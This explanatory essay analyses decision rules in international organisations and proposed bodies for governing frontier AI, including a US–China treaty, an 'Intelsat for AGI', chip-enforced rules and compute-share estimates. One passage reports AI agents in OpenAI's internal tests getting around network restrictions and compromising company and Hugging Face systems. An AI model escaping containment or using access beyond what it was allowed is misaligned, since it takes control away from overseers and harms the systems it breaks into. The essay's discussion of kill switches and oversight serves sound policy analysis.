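Few studies measure how long individual decisions take. Schulz and Koenig (2000) describe one by Sloot and Verschuren, who looked at European Commission proposals from five years between 1975 and 1986 and found that the voting rule in the Council had no effect on how long a proposal took. Schulz and Koenig think the method was flawed. The finding also calls for caution because governments seldom outvoted each other during most of that period, even where the treaty let them, so the formal rule was a poor guide to how decisions were made.

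The gap is wider for emergencies. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* finds that researchers lack good tools for comparing how fast organisations respond, and proposes timing three stages separately, the first two being recognising a crisis and making a decision. NATO's part in the 2011 Libyan war shows why the stages matter. France, Britain and the United States were already bombing Libyan forces when Turkey blocked NATO's planning because France wanted political control to stay outside the alliance. A count of NATO's decisions that year would not show the delay, or that some members had acted without waiting for the alliance.

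### What a count of decisions leaves out

*Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* covers close to 37,000 policy acts by 13 organisations from 1980 to 2015. These range from admitting new members to managing staff, and a simple count gives them all equal weight. The researchers who studied 30 organisations accept that a body could pass fewer decisions because it has become more efficient, or pass more to look busy. They still think that rising output usually means smoother decision-making. The Security Council passed more resolutions in the 1990s, when the great powers vetoed less, and the WTO's output fell as its members quarrelled.

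That defence is reasonable for speed but not for compliance. If a majority body passes ten rules and states obey half of them, it has achieved less than a consensus body that passes six equally demanding rules that all states obey. Maggi and Morelli's model gives a reason to expect such a difference in compliance, which a study of output alone could not detect.

The written rule may also be a poor guide to how members decide. Many organisations that allow votes hardly ever hold them. Blake and Payton argue that a rule matters even when nobody uses it, because members know who would win a vote. At the Inter-American Development Bank, for example, most decisions are by consensus, but the bank has withdrawn loan proposals that would have lost a vote. The written rule is therefore worth recording, though a majority rule may work very differently in two bodies whose members have different habits.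 Gould regards the spread of consensus as a move towards opacity. It does make research harder, since a meeting without a vote leaves no list of who was for and against.

### What delegates, experts and citizens think

Forethought summarises a 2022 article by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, who surveyed about 1,000 delegates to about 50 organisations. Delegates rated their own organisation's ability to solve problems lower if it decided by consensus, and higher if membership was regional, the secretariat was autonomous and delegates engaged in real deliberation. Regional membership, deliberation and access for non-state groups were also associated with higher ratings for legitimacy. Forethought gives the direction of these relationships but not their size.

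Forethought's list includes no link between consensus and legitimacy. This counts against the common argument that consensus makes decisions more acceptable, although the absence of a link in one survey does not rule one out. The finding on problem-solving is also uncertain, because delegates may well blame the consensus rule for years of blocked meetings when the real obstacle is that governments want incompatible things. Those disagreements might also be why the governments chose consensus.

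The results on secretariats differ by measure, so it is risky to rely on only one. In the study of 30 organisations, giving more power to independent officials and courts was associated with lower output. The short-term score fell from 1.14 at the lower quartile of delegated power to 1.02 at the upper quartile. Yet delegates thought organisations with autonomous secretariats solved problems better. *Beyond institutional design*, which uses governments' evaluations of international organisations and a survey of their staff, also finds that organisations perform better when they can make policy without interference from states. Perhaps independent officials improve decisions but make states more cautious about passing them.

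*Beyond institutional design* adds that a founding treaty cannot guarantee this independence, which comes from alliances with groups such as NGOs and other international bodies, and from work so technical that governments find it hard to interfere. If so, formal rules explain less than the studies of voting assume. Technical bodies would also have some advantage, at least as long as governments do not see their work as political.

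Dellmuth and Tallberg gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about the procedures and performance of seven international organisations. Both kinds of information changed how legitimate people thought an organisation was. A slow body may therefore lose support over its results even if its rules are fair, and a fast body may lose support over its procedures. However, the study measured citizens' opinions, and an excluded government has its own interests, which public approval would not satisfy.

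### Does wider participation make rules shallower?

In Gilligan's model, a reluctant newcomer makes a rule shallower only if every member must accept the same policy. The pollution example shows how much this can matter if all eleven states pollute equally and states outside an agreement do nothing.

| Agreement | What members promise | Cut in total pollution |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven, one rule | 20% each | 20% |
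| The five most willing, one rule | 40% each | 18% |
| All eleven, separate promises | Five promise 40%, and the other six between 5% and 30% | 28% |

The small club requires the deepest cuts from its members but reduces the total least. If the other six later join on its terms, the total cut rises to 40%, the largest of any option, but they have to be persuaded. Separate promises achieve most of that cut without the need to persuade anyone, provided that the reluctant states are offering more than they would have done anyway.

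The example also helps to interpret the finding in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that the GATT and the WTO increased trade less as they grew. Members of those bodies make separate tariff promises, so on Gilligan's account new members should not have weakened the old members' commitments. But the average can fall even if the old members keep their promises unchanged. When six states with weaker promises join the five at 40%, the average drops to 28%. Testing Gilligan's model would require following the original members' obligations over time.

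Separate obligations suit some subjects, such as emissions, where one country can make larger cuts than its neighbour. They do not suit the use of radio frequencies near a border, where neighbouring countries have to follow the same plan for each frequency.

#### Debate, outside groups and departures

A study of the procedures of 114 organisations, as they stood in 2016, found that larger organisations had more provisions that encourage discussion, both when setting the agenda and when negotiating. The researchers had expected large organisations to restrict debate to save time. Larger organisations may encourage discussion because they have more differences to settle before they can decide. The researchers assumed that such debate slows decisions, but did not measure how long decisions took.

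The benefit of giving companies, NGOs and scientific groups access seems to depend on the voting rule. In the study of 30 organisations, moving from fairly closed to fairly open access was associated with a fall of 0.17 in the long-term output score where states had kept their vetoes, and a rise of 0.24 where majority voting was most extensive. The Organization of American States opened up to outside groups in 1997, but its output scores rose only after it extended majority voting in 2002. A plausible explanation is that outsiders bring useful information and proposals, but under consensus one hostile government can block them.

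Between 1945 and 2014, states were more likely to withdraw from organisations with more authority, and this effect was stronger for democracies. Authority can come from powerful officials or courts as well as from majority voting, so these withdrawals cannot be attributed to voting rules alone. They suggest that studies of current members miss some of the states that most disliked the arrangement.

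### How much of this concerns technology?

Very little of the statistical evidence is specifically about bodies that regulate technology. Blake and Payton's data include telecommunications, transport and scientific organisations, but they give no separate estimates for these. The study of 30 organisations does not establish whether its results hold across subjects. The study of debate covers 114 organisations, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it measures procedures rather than results. In *Making global public policy work*, Coen, Kreienkamp and colleagues (2022) asked experts how well organisations perform in seven fields, none of which was technology: climate change, development, finance, investment, migration, security and trade.

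| Study | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Blake and Payton | 266 organisations founded from 1944 to 2005 | Founders choose rules to suit the subject and the number of members |
| Tallberg and Vikberg | General-purpose and single-task organisations | Members' political systems are related to design only in general-purpose bodies |
| Study of output | 30 organisations, 1980 to 2011 | More majority voting goes with more decisions in the long run, though the estimate is sensitive to method |
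| Lundgren and colleagues | Five organisations, 1980 to 2015 | Agendas change in bursts, and decision rules affect the pattern |
| Panke, Polat and Hohlstein | About 1,000 delegates, about 50 organisations | Delegates see consensus bodies as worse at solving problems |
| *Beyond institutional design* | Government evaluations and a staff survey | Independence from states improves performance, and formal rules cannot guarantee it |
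| Gilligan | A theoretical model, with examples | Wide membership need not mean shallow rules if obligations can differ |

Studying a change of procedure within one technology body can be more informative than comparing a telecommunications union with a development bank. The clearest case is the IMO's switch to tacit acceptance after years of stalled safety amendments. The organisation and its subject stayed the same, which removes much of the selection problem. But the switch mainly changed what happens when a government does nothing, so it is better evidence for choosing a good default than for replacing consensus with majority votes.

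## Proposed decision rules for a small body over frontier AI

A good default would matter even more for a body that approves or restricts frontier AI than it did for the IMO, because some mistakes with AI may be irreversible. Researchers have published several designs detailed enough to work out who could act, who could block a decision and what would happen if members disagreed.

### A council of the United States and China

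The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

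The draft treaty sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance.
- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, although a technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus. It appoints the director-general who runs the technical body, and either country can veto that body's decisions. Other states can join but have no vote. The council may invite some of them to its debates, and all of them can recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the two council members agree.

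Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as fast and realistic. They argue that a treaty is easier to adapt if few parties have to consent to changes, and that no treaty would work without the two countries that lead in AI. They add that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

However, consensus makes it equally hard to tighten the limits, and a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the treaty's limit. At that rate, a training run within the limit could match its ability after one year. The treaty also restricts research on training methods, which should slow this progress if states comply.

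#### A deadlock over a training run

Suppose a Chinese company plans a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP. China must give the technical body access to the training code and data, along with an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. If the American refuses, the run does not start. China could ask the technical body for an exception, but the United States can veto that too.

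The default is therefore no. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for such a default, although it is mainly about control inside AI companies. It argues that meaningful control over an irreversible decision requires someone who can prevent or limit it beforehand, and compares this to a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket.

A launch controller does not usually have a rival rocket to protect, whereas an American inspector might refuse a harmless Chinese run for commercial reasons. China could do the same to American runs, so each government has some reason to treat the other fairly. A French company would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but France would have no inspector who could refuse American or Chinese runs in return.

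The default is less clear once a training run has begun. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. But either council member can veto the body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. If the veto covers pauses, the United States could keep an American run going over China's objections, since the inspectors' approval is required only before training starts. Scher and colleagues could close this gap by adding that a pause stands until both countries agree to lift it.

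#### A deadlock over an emergency limit

The director-general can issue an emergency order without the council when delay would be a security risk. The order can change the FLOP limits, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. It takes effect at once and lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it.

Suppose the director-general learns on 1 March that a new method makes some runs above 10²³ FLOP dangerous, and issues an emergency order lowering the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³. The United States wants to keep the lower limit and China does not. Because they disagree, the order lapses at the end of March and the limit returns to 10²⁴. If they disagreed over a single run instead, the run would be stopped.

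In this example the lapse might do little harm, because runs between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would still need approval from both countries' inspectors, and the United States could refuse every one. Other emergency orders have no such backup. The draft requires states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the director-general lowered that number to eight and the council disagreed, owners of clusters of nine to 16 chips could stop declaring them after 30 days.

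The order may not last that long. One clause keeps emergency changes in force for 30 days, but another gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. If the veto covers emergency orders, China could cancel this one on the first day.

One remedy would be to keep an emergency limit until both countries agreed to lift it. That would match the default for training runs, but it would let the director-general and one council member restrict an activity indefinitely. The two countries might then find it harder to agree on a director-general. The draft has no fallback if they can't agree, and without a director-general nobody could issue emergency orders. A smaller change would be to extend the limit from 30 days to six months, which would give the technical body more time to gather evidence.

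#### Inspections and action by one state

Any party can request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it by consensus. China and the United States can therefore each block inspections on their own territory.

Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how well that rule works.

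The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China run their own verification efforts and giving both all the information the technical body collects. If a state finds credible evidence of a forbidden project, it can act alone. It should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, but in an emergency or as a last resort it can use cyberattacks or military strikes against AI hardware. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but a council member that carried out the action can block a finding against itself.

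Both China and the United States must therefore consent to an inspection in either country, but neither has to consent to an attack. Scher and colleagues argue that states would protect themselves whatever a treaty permitted, and that written conditions may prevent some abuse. But a state that cannot obtain an inspection has one fewer peaceful way to check its suspicions. Adopting the chemical weapons default would help, but it would require each country to open sensitive sites to its main rival. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country might make that easier to accept.

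States without a seat on the council would also find it hard to leave. They would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable their larger chip clusters and their equipment for making advanced chips. If they later resumed forbidden work, the others could still attack it. In many organisations a right to leave protects states that lack a veto, but here it would offer little protection.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

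In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different design, in which governments would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation in which the United States at first held a majority of the votes. He expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them to give others something concrete to criticise.

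The nine founders would be Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own | 10% |
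| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need only a simple majority. The United States has 52% of the vote, so it could make these decisions alone, and the others could not pass anything without it.

Major decisions include what goals and limits to give the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights to the public. These decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States can veto them because the other members together hold less than two thirds of the votes. Any four founders can also block them.

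The nine founders together hold 67%, barely more than two thirds. Without outside support, a proposal would fail if it lost almost any founder's vote. New Zealand might be an exception. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2%, and the others could pass a proposal without it. With enough votes from outside the group, the United States would need only five of the eight other founders.

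MacAskill defends the American majority as a condition of American participation. He thinks the most likely alternative is that the United States develops AGI by itself or through its companies, which would leave other countries with less control. He also values quick decisions on ordinary matters. He concedes that the founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but suspects that a group this small is the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

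#### The counting rule in the draft treaty

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix has a different voting rule from his main proposal. Major decisions need two thirds of the "vote share", with no separate requirement for the founders' agreement. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, and the treaty does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total. The treaty is also unclear about whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes if those countries have not joined the project.

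| How votes count | American share | Share of all nine founders | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity counts towards the total | 52% | 67% | No |
| Companies hold the 23%, and only voting shares count | 52/77, or 67.5% | 67/77, or 87.0% | Yes |
| As above, and the 10% also carries no votes | 52/67, or 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

"Vote share" most naturally means a share of the votes that countries can cast. On that reading, if companies buy the whole 23%, the second or third row applies, and the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. This is probably an oversight, because one of MacAskill's main aims is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

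The problem could arise on the first day, because buyers would acquire the 23% in stages. Before any sales, the voting shares would add up to at most 77% of the planned total. If the 10% carries votes, the United States would lose its two-thirds majority once other countries had bought more than one percentage point, since 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. But the list of major decisions does not include the timing of sales, so the United States could probably delay the sales.

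Adding the founders' requirement to the treaty would prevent the United States from deciding alone. So would requiring two thirds of all equity, including equity whose owners cannot vote. Under the second rule, if companies held the whole 23%, the eight smaller founders could together block a major decision, because the United States and the countries in good standing would have only 62%.

#### Decisions before deployment

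The list of major decisions covers deploying a model but does not mention starting or pausing its training. The United States could therefore probably decide alone whether to continue a dangerous training run.

AI can cause harm before anyone decides to deploy it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions. The agents compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A vote on deployment would have come too late to prevent the incident.

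MacAskill also proposes physical controls that could partly offset the smaller founders' lack of votes. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and using them would require the consent of six founders. If each founder could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand, with perhaps 0.2% of the votes, could stop a system that the United States had voted to run.

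The draft treaty lacks these controls. Half the computing power would be on American territory, where the government might be able to disable the switches. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The founders would therefore need to test the switches regularly, including those in the United States.

Countries outside the founding group would have little influence. Half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India, the most populous country, would receive about 0.9%. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy equity to get one.

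The treaty is meant to be temporary. Governments would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat's temporary terms gave other countries a chance to bargain for more votes later. That might not work here, because the United States could need its partners less once the project had built AGI.

### Rules enforced by AI chips

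Both designs so far depend on states obeying decisions they dislike. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a way to build the rules into AI chips. Each chip would contain a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations, such as training above a certain size without safety checks. It would accept new rules only if enough participating governments had signed them with their own cryptographic keys.

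An outvoted state could not simply ignore a new rule when using the chips it already has. Such chips could therefore allow majority voting among states that would otherwise need unanimity in Maggi and Morelli's model. But the protection would weaken over time, because a state that can make chips could gradually replace them with unrestricted ones.

#### Named approvers

In the configuration that Aarne and Petrie analyse most closely, a few named approvers must all sign any change. They would probably be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share the role of one approver. Because every approver has a veto, no group can use the rules to disadvantage another. But the approver least worried about a danger decides how far the others can tighten the rules. If the initial rules are strict, the most cautious approver decides how far the others can relax them.

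Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. Chips without current rules would lock. If the approvers (say, the United States, China and the European Union) could not agree on replacements before the rules expired, AI computing would shut down everywhere. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, deadlock over an emergency limit would restore the looser rule.

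Such a shutdown would favour the approver that could best manage without AI, and any approver that had secretly learned to bypass the locks, whose chips would keep working. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the old rules during a disagreement. The number of signatures required for an extension determines who benefits from a deadlock.

| Signatures needed from three approvers | What happens in a deadlock | Main risk |
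|---|---|---|
| One | The old rules continue if any approver wants them to | An approver agrees to stricter rules but secretly extends the old ones for its own chips |
| Two | The old rules continue if two approvers want them to | Two approvers threaten the third with a shutdown |
| Three | The chips lock unless all agree to an extension | Any approver can threaten the others with a shutdown |

Aarne and Petrie suggest a majority, here two of the three. They mention, as an argument for making extensions harder, that the threat of a shutdown could force reluctant states to share AI's benefits or accept more safety measures. States could also use the same threat to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

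Fallback rules would reduce the harm from deadlock. Expired chips could still run small computations and models the approvers had already judged safe. A hospital could keep using an existing model while developers of new frontier models had to wait. Aarne and Petrie think such rules would be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

They also consider rules that can only become looser. A government could start with a ban on most large computations, perhaps after a serious accident, and add exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. This would protect users from later abuse of the system, but it would leave no way to restrict an activity that proved more dangerous than expected.

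#### Votes instead of named approvers

New rules could instead require k of n votes, with some states holding more votes than others. Large companies might also have enough bargaining power to obtain a vote.

If there are n votes and a proposal needs k to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes. With ten votes and seven needed, that is four, since three opponents would still leave seven supporters. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which would be three. A state that negotiated for three votes, believing they gave it a veto, would be mistaken.

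The difference matters because a majority could misuse its power. It might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or pressure a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes on their own. If a decision needs seven of ten votes, blocking it takes four, so at most two states could have such a veto. A third great power would have to accept the risk of being outvoted, or insist on raising the requirement to eight votes so that three votes would be enough to block.

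A supermajority could restrain a state that was gaining dangerous power through AI, but if certain named states had to approve every decision, any of them could block action against itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept a supermajority rule if they did not know which of them it would be used against. The United States and China probably expect that it would be used against one of them, since they have the leading developers.

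*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) illustrates the weaknesses of both systems in a software simulation. Three companies shared a decision rule and could propose changes to it. When two of three votes were enough, a change that harmed one company passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. Companies proposing opposite corrections could also win in turn, so the rule kept switching back and forth. When every company had to agree and the data contained errors, a company that was wrong blocked a correct change in 32 of 200 cases.

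The simulation resolved these conflicts by upholding a veto only if an independent laboratory confirmed the disputed facts, but it assumed that the laboratory was always right. Experts could not settle a dispute about the future behaviour of a new AI model so easily. The veto rule may still be useful for narrower questions, such as whether a training run exceeded its FLOP limit.

The larger obstacle is that secure chips of this kind are not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proposals for international control of AI computing still depend on mechanisms that do not yet meet the standard governments would need, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Manufacturers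 would then need more time to produce new chips or adapt old ones, so the draft treaty relies on inspectors at first.

### A core group within a wider summit

The designs above give a small group power over training or deployment. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement for the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The summits would have two tracks, one on governing the most advanced AI and the other on using AI in the public interest.

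They suggest 16 possible members for the first track: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies would take part too, perhaps only as observers. The core members would set the first track's agenda and vote two years in advance on which country should host each summit. The host would set the second track's agenda and make the final decision on what its summit produced.

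The Bletchley summit already had something like this division. Its 28 participants signed a declaration on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders agreed to another statement on the second day.

Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group in the first track is more likely to reach concrete agreements, while the second track gives other countries a chance to contribute. But those countries would have no vote on the first track's agenda, so they would mostly have a say over AI's benefits and not over the control of its most dangerous forms.

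The proposal does not specify how many votes a prospective host would need. If each of the 16 members had one vote, a simple majority would require nine votes and a two-thirds majority 11. The European Union and its five member states on the list would have six votes, just enough to block a two-thirds decision, while the United States and China would have one each. Under consensus, either country could prevent the other from hosting.

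There is also no fallback if the members fail to choose a host or agree on an agenda. This matters less than it would in Scher and colleagues' treaty, because the summits produce voluntary commitments. A deadlock might cancel a meeting or produce a vague declaration, but it would not by itself permit or stop a training run.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO's rule is more precise than the summit proposal's, since its Council can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. If all 38 founding members voted, 26 could pass a decision and 13 could block it.

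According to Magliveras, members will pay by contribution class, a system borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also consider their level of development and ability to pay. A rich member could therefore pay much more than a poor one, though each has one vote. A member that objects to a decision can leave after a year's notice, but must still pay what it owes.

This procedure makes it easier to act than consensus between two rivals would. But it offers less protection to a state with a leading AI industry, because other members could outvote it on rules that mainly affect its own companies. WAICO's founding agreement gives the organization no specific power to approve or stop training runs, so members have not had to accept the most serious form of this risk.

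### Who can act, who can block and what happens otherwise

| Decision | Who can approve it | Who can block it | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty: a monitored training run | American and Chinese inspectors together | Either country | The run does not start |
| US–China treaty: keeping an emergency limit | Both council members | Either country | The limit lapses after 30 days |
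| US–China treaty: an inspection | Both council members | Either country | No inspection, but a state with credible evidence can act alone |
| Intelsat for AGI: an ordinary decision | The United States | The United States | The proposal fails |
| Intelsat for AGI: a major decision, main proposal | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States, any four founders, or more than a third of the votes | The proposal fails |
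| Intelsat for AGI: a major decision, draft treaty | Two thirds of votes, possibly the United States alone | The United States and, on some counts, a large enough group of others | The proposal fails |
| Chip rules with named approvers | All approvers | Any approver | The old rules expire and chips lock, unless enough approvers extend them |
| Chip rules with k of n votes | Holders of k votes | Holders of n − k + 1 votes | As above, if the rules expire |
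| Two-track summit: choice of host | Core members, by an unspecified margin | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| WAICO: a Council decision | Two thirds of those voting, if consensus fails | More than a third of those voting | The proposal fails |

In Intelsat for AGI, a failed vote on deployment keeps a model out of use, while a failed vote on enforcement leaves a violation unpunished. The project could require a supermajority to deploy a model but allow a much smaller group to suspend one. That would make it harder for the United States to proceed alone, but would also let a few members interrupt a service that others had come to depend on.

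#### Disputes about which rule applies

A high voting threshold protects members only if other members cannot avoid it by reclassifying a decision. The Security Council has had this problem because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. In 1948 the Soviet Union used one veto to stop the Council from treating a proposal on Czechoslovakia as procedural, and a second to defeat the proposal itself.

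Intelsat for AGI could have the opposite problem, because its draft treaty lists major decisions but does not specify who would settle a dispute about the list. If a simple majority could settle it, the United States might rule that using a powerful model internally is not deployment, and then approve that use alone. MacAskill would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, when the project had achieved AGI. The same committee could classify disputed decisions, as long as the United States could not appoint its members alone.

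Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the director-general decides whether a danger is urgent enough for an emergency order. WAICO's members may vote only after exhausting every effort to reach consensus, but they could disagree about when they have done so. A fixed negotiating period would make it clearer when voting may begin, though it could encourage a confident majority to wait for the deadline.

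## Whether a small body could govern frontier AI

The designs for a small body assume that a few members can control frontier AI. To do so, the members need to have most of the world's computing power, make their own companies obey, and act before others copy the leading models. In late 2026 the United States and China come close to meeting these conditions for training new models, but not for the use of models that anyone can download.

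### Who has the computing power

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the research group Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate where they go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share rose from between 60% and 63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures.

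China may have more computing power than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but this estimate is expected to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. China's own production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

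Ownership is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government could therefore stop a training run through the owner of the data centre, even if the developer refused to cooperate. But Epoch AI notes that much of the world's computing power is not used by the top developers, so a rule aimed only at them would leave other companies with enough hardware to catch up.

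According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, chip production is a binding constraint on AI, which gives the United States more leverage over who receives chips. But the United States shares control of the supply with other countries. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, South Korea makes most of their specialised memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the manufacturing equipment. Taiwan's membership in a small body would be awkward because China objects to organisations that treat Taiwan as a state. The WTO avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory.

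### How quickly others catch up

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so the rest of the world can run a comparable model after about the same delay.

Estimates of this delay vary with the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first public proprietary model to reach the same score. By this measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for general ability in early 2026, but six to seven months for cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six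 to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But Epoch AI's estimate rose slightly from about three months in October 2025, so it is not clear that the gap is closing.

If a newly released model turns out to be dangerous, a small body would have about three to seven months before anyone could download a similar one, or longer if it inspected models before release. Either period is short by the standards of international negotiation. The CCW's two-year mandate on autonomous weapons, for example, is more than three times as long as a seven-month delay.

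Downloading a model is easier than running it. The leading open model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but almost any government could, since 64 chips would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price of an H100. People can already do harm with open models for less money. Epoch AI found that one such model, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

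#### How many states would have to take part

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. If both trends continue, the share of its new chips that a country needs to reach that ability shrinks by a factor of about 7.5 each year.

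A country that receives 1% of new computing power, while the United States receives 72%, would then need a little over two years before it could train the models the United States can train today. About 18% goes to countries other than the United States and China, so at most 18 of them can have a 1% share. Including the United States and China, at most 20 states could therefore train such models by early 2029. The real number is probably smaller because chips are unevenly spread and American companies own many of the data centres abroad.

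| What the body would control | States needed at the end of 2026 | States needed in early 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most capable models of the day | Two: the United States and China | Two, or a few more |
| Supply of advanced chips | About six: those two, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | About six, unless other countries build their own supply chains |
| Training of models as capable as the best of 2026 | Two | Up to about 20 |
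| Use of models that anyone can download | Nearly all | Nearly all |

These estimates are rough, but the difference between the rows is large enough to matter. Two countries could slow the frontier's advance for some years, much longer than they could keep an ability that exists today to themselves.

### Government control over the companies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A government can therefore act against a leading developer within days if its law already gives it the power. China has similar control over its own companies through the safety assessments it has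 required for many public AI services since 2023.

This control has limits. The National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend research on cryptography, but a later statement suggests that they are continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). An order would be stronger than a request, but even an order could not recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

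#### An agreement among the developers

The companies might also restrain themselves. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and raising the limits as safeguards improved. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for shared standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

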